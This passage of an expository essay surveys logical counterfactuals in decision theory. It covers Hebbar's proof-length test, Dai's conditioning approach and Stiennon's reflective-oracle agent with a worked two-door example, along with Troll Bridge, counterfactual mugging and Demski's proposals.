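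This test could distinguish C from X even when both have probability one half. Suppose the shortest proof of what the program returns has 1,000 lines, and the shortest proof of whether the digit is even has 2,000. If the two computations have nothing in common, proving both takes 3,000 lines, so A and C are independent. The shortest way to settle X will normally be to settle A and C first, which also takes about 3,000 lines. Proving A and X together then takes 3,000 lines rather than 4,000, and proving C and X together takes 3,000 rather than 5,000. X is the derived fact because it is related to both A and C, which are unrelated to each other.

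It also correctly gives the opposite answer when a program computes X from an unrelated source and then sets C to match. In that case, the shortest proof about C goes through A and X, and C is the derived fact. The simplicity ranking could not distinguish the two cases, because the sentences are equally long in both.

The test still depends on the choice of axioms, because someone who took X as an axiom could prove it in one line. Finding a shortest proof is also usually impractical, and heuristic arguments have no agreed definition. Hebbar presents the idea as a proposal and wants to check whether its graphs match intuition. The full procedure in *Operationalizing FDT* still begins with an intuitive guess at the graph, which the agent then revises until the independences fit. Hebbar says that a proper formalization would remove this step.

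### What a graph leaves open

Suppose we found the correct graph. If it had no connection between A and Y, changing A would leave Y the same, and there would be only one counterfactual. But if A affects Y, the graph shows that Y depends on A and on some background factor Z without showing how.

A less reliable driver might rescue 70% of the travellers who would pay and 50% of those who wouldn't. If you pay and are in town, the chance that the driver would have rescued you even if you had been someone who doesn't pay is 71% if the driver's errors follow the first kernel described earlier, and 29% if they follow the second. The arrows are the same in both cases. Pearl's method needs the equations as well as the arrows, so a graph of logic would be only part of a thick counterfactual.

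FDT may not need the rest, because thin counterfactuals for the same kernel differ only after an agent observes the outcome, and Hebbar's agent forgets that observation. It compares a 70% chance of rescue with a 50% chance, and both kernels give those figures.

Hebbar's agent never updates on any observation, for a separate reason. Suppose a fair coin determines whether someone wakes once (heads) or twice (tails), with no memory of any other waking. On one common view, waking makes tails twice as likely as heads. An agent that also credits its decision with the winnings from both wakings counts the second waking twice, and will bet on tails at odds of 4 to 1. Refusing to update removes the double counting. Hebbar considers this a serious drawback, partly because it requires an arbitrary distinction between working something out and reading it off a calculator.

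### Conditioning without a graph

An agent that doesn't update on its observations may not need a causal graph. In Wei Dai's alternative, the agent has a logically uncertain distribution, conditions it on the statement "this source code outputs this policy" for each policy, and chooses the policy with the best expected result. Dai finds this simpler and more elegant than causal graphs and knows of no compelling argument for the graphs.

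The thin counterfactuals strengthen Dai's case. An agent that chooses its policy in advance never has to decide whether to hold C or X fixed, because that question is about a coin that has already landed. Conditioning also leads to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, and nobody has to decide which program depends on which.

The evidential version of UDT still has the difficulties described earlier with actions that the agent is certain, or almost certain, it won't take. Logical XOR blackmail adds another difficulty. An agent that has already proved the XOR statement and conditions on burning the $10 will conclude that it is going to live, so it burns the money. To refuse, it would have to ignore the proof, and therefore be updateless about logic as well as observations. Dai acknowledges that the evidential version has unresolved problems and supports work on the causal alternative, but doubts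 that this work will solve them.

### Whether there is a right answer to find

The right counterfactual may also not exist. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the difficulty with counterpossibles as technical rather than philosophical, and jessicata (2026), in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, replies that it is both difficult and philosophical. jessicata considers suppositions that a program halts or returns a value when it doesn't. A theory such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can prove what any halting program returns, so adding a false supposition about that output makes the theory inconsistent. jessicata concludes that counterfactuals about computations don't exist and that FDT, which needs them, can't be adequately formalized. jessicata aims this argument only at FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares published it, not at UDT or at conditioning on logical facts.

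The inconsistency rules out only readings that keep all of the theory's other consequences. Abram Demski, who worked on these questions at MIRI, points to toy models that avoid it. In one, modal UDT, an agent treats an action as possible if a certain proof system can't rule it out. Although the agent is deterministic, this gives it a well-defined set of possible worlds to compare.

Demski also suggests that logical counterfactuals may be partly subjective, as probabilities are for a Bayesian. Two people can assign different probabilities without either making a mistake, as long as each person's probabilities are coherent.

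In an example from Chris_Leong, two people each choose A or B, and a predictor tells each of them one fact. The first learns that the other person will choose A. The second learns that the other person will make the same choice as they do. When considering B, the first person will hold the other's choice fixed, while the second will hold the match fixed and suppose that the other switches too. These are the two answers to the coin problem. Both facts are true of the same situation, and Chris_Leong concludes that logical counterfactuals are more about what someone knows than about the world.

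Subjective counterfactuals would still have to meet some constraints. Demski favours requiring that they fit the agent's ordinary conditional predictions, and that supposing what you actually did gives what actually happened. The second condition rules out the thin counterfactual in which nothing carries over from the actual case, because someone who took a1 and saw Y = 1 would then have to say that taking a1 might have led to something else. But both extreme kernels satisfy the two conditions, so the conditions don't settle the choice between 71% and 29%.

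## Choosing the counterfactual that brings the most utility

On 5 September 2018, Stiennon proposed a way to choose among thin counterfactuals without finding the right one in logic. The agent uses whichever thin counterfactual gives it the highest expected utility according to its prior, the probabilities it has before it observes anything. The estimates have to agree with what happens when the agent acts on them. This mostly prevents wishful thinking, in which the agent would simply pick the counterfactual that makes its prospects look best.

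Stiennon's earlier attempt, *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy*, started from a logical inductor's early beliefs, filtered out whatever later knowledge revealed about the agent's action, and added the rest. Stiennon then found that the theorem and examples needed a different measure of shared information, and that the results depended largely on which knowledge was filtered.

### An environment for testing counterfactuals

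The new agent works in a family of decision problems that Stiennon had designed so that agents with good counterfactuals do well. The design addresses a weakness of exploration, the occasional random actions that keep every option's probability above zero. In Agent Simulates Predictor, Newcomb's predictor has less computing power than the agent and can't tell when the agent will explore. An agent that normally takes one box therefore finds box B full on the rare occasions it randomly takes both. By conditioning on its actions, it values taking both at $1,001,000 and taking one at $1,000,000, so it starts taking both every time. The predictor can foresee this change and leaves box B empty.

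The agent could instead use an early stage of a logical inductor to decide whether to explore, so that the predictor can work out the decision. But the later stages can also compute the result, so they again assign probability zero to the actions the agent won't take.

Stiennon's environment represents this growth in knowledge by a single observation. It has five variables:

- E controls exploration. It usually has the value ∗, for no exploration, but with probability ε it is a random action that the agent is forced to take.
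- S is a hidden state. All its values are equally likely, and it is independent of E.
- O is the observation, which encodes both E and S. Each combination of the two has its own observation, but the agent doesn't know the code.
- A is the action.
- U is the utility, which depends on the action and the hidden state.

The agent's prior, P, gives the joint probabilities of E, O, A and U. Each observation occurs with only one value of E, so the agent can work out from P whether it is exploring, but it can't work out directly which observations share a hidden state. Here, a thin counterfactual is a guess at the code. It matches each observation the agent might get when free to choose with the observations it would get in the same state if forced to act.

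An agent that ignored O could still condition on each action because it sometimes explores, but it would waste the information about S. If it simply updated on O, it would learn that it wasn't exploring, and some actions would have probability zero.

### How the agent chooses

Stiennon writes the agent as three functions. The first, cfact, estimates the utility of an action a after an observation o. It uses a thin counterfactual to infer the hidden state from o, forgets o while keeping the inferred state, and then conditions on a. When the agent is free to choose, the estimate is

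[(ε/n) · F + (1 − ε) · q · C] / [(ε/n) + (1 − ε) · q]

Here n is the number of actions, and q is the probability that the agent chooses a after seeing o. C is the average utility when it chooses a, and F is the average utility when it is forced to take a in what the thin counterfactual treats as the same state. If q is zero, the estimate is F, so the agent never has to divide zero by zero.

The second function, utility, scores a thin counterfactual using the prior's figures for the cases where the agent explores and the highest cfact estimate for the others. The third, agent, finds the thin counterfactual with the highest score and outputs its estimate for every action. The environment then carries out the action with the highest estimate, unless E overrides it.

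These definitions are circular, because the prior has to describe the behaviour of an agent that uses that same prior. If the agent tried to simulate the environment, the simulation would contain the agent simulating the environment, and so on forever. Stiennon avoids this with a reflective oracle, a device that Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) designed in *Reflective Oracles* for programs that reason about one another. A program can ask the oracle whether another program returns 1 with probability greater than p, even if the other program consults the same oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

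The oracle avoids paradoxes by answering some questions randomly. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program will return 1 with probability greater than one half, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite yes or no would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly one half, and at that threshold either answer is allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle exists that handles all such questions consistently, and they use it to define agents that follow CDT. They give each agent a program that specifies what every action would cause, whereas Stiennon's agent has to choose its own counterfactual.

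The function `utility` seems to need a counterfactual too, because it calculates what would happen if the agent used a given thin counterfactual. Stiennon replies that the agent is a program, and that programs come with their own thick notion of counterfactual. We can run the function with a different thin counterfactual as its input and see what it returns, and the code determines what changes and what stays fixed.

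This works for a function's inputs, but the original problem was about a fixed program's output. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski observes that someone outside a decision problem can put different agents into it and compare the results, while for an agent inside it, things are just the way they are. Stiennon's agent only substitutes one thin counterfactual for another, and P still describes the agent's actual behavior.

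### An example with two doors

Suppose that a prize worth 1 is behind the left or the right door with equal probability, and the agent opens one of them. The exploration rate is 0.1. There are six possible signals:

| | Prize on the left | Prize on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Free to choose (probability 0.9) | Signal 1 | Signal 2 |
| Forced to open left (0.05) | Signal 3 | Signal 4 |
| Forced to open right (0.05) | Signal 5 | Signal 6 |

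The agent knows which row a signal belongs to, but not which column. If it knew the columns, it would win whenever it was free to choose and half the time when it was forced, for the highest possible expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

The prior shows that forced openings win after signals 3 and 6 and lose after signals 4 and 5. The agent has to decide which of these signals go with signal 1 and which with signal 2, so there are four thin counterfactuals. Suppose that the prior describes an agent that always opens the winning door when it can. The estimates are then as follows:

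| Matched with signal 1 | Matched with signal 2 | Left and right after signal 1 | Left and right after signal 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 (true) | 4 and 6 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.95 |
| 4 and 6 | 3 and 5 | 0.947 and 1 | 1 and 0.947 | 0.95 |
| 4 and 5 | 3 and 6 | 0.947 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.926 |
| 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0.947 | 0.926 |

The second row swaps the two states whenever the agent explores. It ties with the truth, although an agent that used it would open the losing door every time. After signal 1, for example, it takes its estimate for the right door from signal 6, where that door wins. The agent never opens the right door after signal 1, so it has no experience to contradict the estimate.

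If the agent used the swapped version with any positive probability, it would sometimes open the wrong door and lose, and the prior would include those losses. If it opened the wrong door with probability q, the estimate for that door would be 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.9q), which is less than 1 unless q is zero. The estimate for the winning door is always below 1 under the swapped version, because it includes a forced loss. The swapped version would therefore score less than 0.95, while the true one scores 0.95 however the agent behaves. The agent would then have no reason to use the swapped version, which contradicts the assumption that it sometimes does. So at every fixed point, where the prior and the agent's behaviour agree, the agent uses the true counterfactual and gets 0.95.

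### What Stiennon proved

Stiennon's first theorem bounds the error in the agent's estimate for the action it takes. If the agent isn't exploring, then with probability at least 1 − √ε, the estimate differs from the true expected utility by less than 4√ε times the maximum utility. With ε = 0.0001, the error is below 0.04 of the maximum with probability at least 0.99. In the door example, the exploration rate ε is 0.1, so the bound exceeds the maximum utility and guarantees nothing. The theorem doesn't cover estimates for actions the agent doesn't take.

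According to the second theorem, apart from forced exploration, the agent gets the highest possible utility, which is that of an agent that knows the code and always takes the best action for the hidden state. The proof supports a slightly weaker claim, because it treats the agent's estimate for its chosen action as exactly equal to the utility it gets. By the first theorem, the two are only approximately equal, since a wrong thin counterfactual can take F from the wrong state. The error is small for actions the agent chooses often, because they have little weight on F, and rarely chosen actions have little effect on the average. In total, the agent falls short of the maximum by at most ε times the range of possible utilities. Some wishful thinking is therefore possible in other problems, but exploration limits how much utility the agent can lose to it.

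Even if the oracle were available, the agent would be impractical, because with ten hidden states and two actions it would have to compare (10!)², or about 13 trillion, thin counterfactuals. The theorems also require that the hidden state be independent of exploration and that utility depend only on the state and the action.

### Whether exploration is a hack

One reader was sure that exploration was a hack, and that good decisions shouldn't require a small chance of acting at random. The reader wanted a theory that relied instead on the uncertainty an agent already has before it finishes thinking, when it might still find a good argument for any option. Another reader asked why nearly all algorithms explore in multi-armed bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. The first reader replied that exploration there provides information for later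 rounds, while in a one-off decision its only purpose is to make the counterfactuals defined.

Stiennon agreed that exploration was a hack but was happy to rely on it for now, because he thought the problem of counterfactuals was separate. The door example supports this separation, since exploration makes all four thin counterfactuals defined but the agent still has to choose among them.

*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, posted on 30 September 2018, keeps the trembling hand but makes it hypothetical. Its example is an agent that is certain it will take $5 rather than $10. If the agent gives any nonzero probability to taking the $10, its estimate for that option becomes correct and it takes the $10. The post therefore considers a series of ever smaller trembles and allows only beliefs that are the limit of such a series. An EDT agent with these beliefs always takes the $10 and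 never has to explore. It was an open question whether the method would work with logical inductors and whether a problem called Troll Bridge could defeat it.

### Troll Bridge

In Troll Bridge, crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as random exploration, a troll blows up the bridge and the utility is −10. Stiennon's environment can't represent this, because the utility of crossing depends on why the agent crossed. Stiennon expected that if someone extended the environment to allow this, the agent would be afraid to cross.

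The cfact formula shows how this can happen. With an exploration rate of 0.1 and two actions, an agent that never crosses by choice estimates the value of crossing at −10, because its estimate is based only on forced crossings. An agent that always crosses by choice estimates the value at (0.05 × −10 + 0.9 × 10) / 0.95, or about 8.9, and keeps crossing. Both are fixed points. When defining the environment, Stiennon counted an agent as doing well only if it does well at every fixed point.

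Agents that reason logically have a worse problem. *Troll Bridge*, a post that credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, relies on Löb's theorem: if a formal system proves "if S is provable, then S is true", it also proves S. Suppose an agent could prove that crossing leads to −10. It would then cross only while exploring or if its logic were inconsistent, and the troll punishes both, so crossing would lead to −10. The agent can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that crossing leads to −10.

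An agent based on a logical inductor might therefore cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and never cross again. A reinforcement learner that doesn't reason logically can start with a high enough expectation for crossing and keep crossing.

One reader thought the agent's reasoning was sane, since an agent that trusts its own consistency because of a proof is inconsistent. *Troll Bridge* argues that this is the wrong way to assess an action. A chess player who thinks "I would have to be crazy to make this move, so I would play the rest of the game badly" will reject good moves without working out where they lead.

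Stiennon suspected that the solution was to explore at every step of a logical inductor's computation, so that if the troll punished exploration at one step, exploration at the step before would succeed. Stiennon hadn't worked this out. The agent's performance in the symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, where two copies of a program each choose whether to cooperate, was also unknown. The environment can't represent that problem, because the other copy's choice isn't a hidden state independent of what the agent does. Stiennon hoped that a more general kind of thin counterfactual would make it possible to represent the problem.

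### Counterfactual mugging

The agent also fails in counterfactual mugging, which *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes as one of the basic motivations for UDT. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks you for $10. On tails it gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10, or $45, but once you know the coin landed heads, paying just costs you $10.

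Stiennon's agent doesn't pay, which Stiennon considers a flaw. The agent forgets its observation but keeps what it inferred about the hidden state, which here includes the coin. It therefore evaluates paying only in the case where the coin landed heads.

Stiennon says that the agent has only one of the two types of updatelessness that Demski distinguished in *Two Types of Updatelessness*. This must be the "all-upside" type, where ignoring some of what you know leaves you better off in your actual situation. In Agent Simulates Predictor, for example, the agent that takes one box gets the million itself. Counterfactual mugging involves the other type, "mixed-upside", because you pay in one case and benefit in another that you no longer believe in, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the prior.

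An agent with both types has less need to choose among thin counterfactuals, because they agree on average before any observation. In the door example, such an agent could compare whole policies, such as "left after signal 1, right after signal 2" (worth 0.95) and the reverse (worth 0.05). It would never have to ask which forced signals go with signal 1. But it still needs an expected utility for every policy, including those it is certain it won't follow.

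*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* gets these estimates by running a logical inductor briefly, choosing a policy from its early beliefs, and then letting that policy use the later beliefs. The agent needs only conditional probabilities and some exploration among policies. Demski concludes that there is a series of counterfactuals, one for each amount of computation the agent could do before choosing, rather than a single correct one to discover, and that some of them have most of the properties we want. The method handles Agent Simulates Predictor and counterfactual mugging, but not Troll Bridge. It also gives no guidance on how long the agent should think before choosing a policy. The agent's beliefs are poor if it thinks too little, but if it thinks too long, it will already know how the coin landed in counterfactual mugging.

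Nobody had solved this by 2025. Demski and colleagues say that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so an agent shouldn't simply act on them. Size is another obstacle, because a policy for such an agent must specify what to do for every set of beliefs it might come to have. A sentence describing all of an inductor's current probabilities is far longer than any sentence it has assigned a probability to. Eisenstat found a way around the size problem in unpublished work, but other difficulties remain. Stiennon's idea for a version of the 2018 agent based on logical inductors was to let traders bet in markets on thin counterfactuals, provided they never learned the price of the agent's own action.

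### The counterfactual an agent would give itself

In *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification*, Demski (2015) had already proposed a different way for agents to choose counterfactuals by their results. Demski argues that the correct logical counterfactual is the one an agent would modify itself to have if it didn't already have it.

In Demski's example, Omega offers an agent called Sandy favourable bets on digits of π that neither can yet compute. Omega can't force Sandy to pay, so it offers a bet only if it predicts that she will pay when she loses. Suppose she would win $12 if a digit is even and lose $10 if it is odd, so that each bet is worth $1 to her on average. Once she computes that the digit is odd, she regards an even digit as impossible and sees paying as a pure loss. Omega foresees this and never offers her a bet. Sandy would therefore want to change herself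 so that she still gives weight to the case where the digit is even.

Demski proposes treating the discovery that a set of sentences is inconsistent as an observation. The agent starts with a probability for each such discovery and chooses a policy that covers all of them, so it can give weight to logically impossible cases as well as possible ones.

By this standard, Stiennon's agent doesn't always use the right counterfactual. If someone offered it the chance today to become an agent that pays in tomorrow's counterfactual mugging, it would gain $45 on average by accepting. Stiennon's rule compares thin counterfactuals but always keeps the hidden state fixed, so none of them would make the agent pay.

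Demski acknowledges two objections. First, the example doesn't fully specify how Sandy makes decisions, so it isn't certain that she would refuse to pay. Second, Omega needs a counterfactual to predict whether Sandy would pay for a bet it hasn't offered, and it may just be forcing that counterfactual on her. A different Omega might reward a different counterfactual. Demski thinks a more general argument answers both objections: an agent that keeps revising its estimate of the best policy will make choices that its earlier self would have wanted to prevent.

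Demski concluded in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (April 2021) that an agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional expectations, because otherwise someone could offer it a set of bets that it would accept and be sure to lose. This supports EDT's counterfactuals, but Demski still considered Troll Bridge a real problem for EDT.
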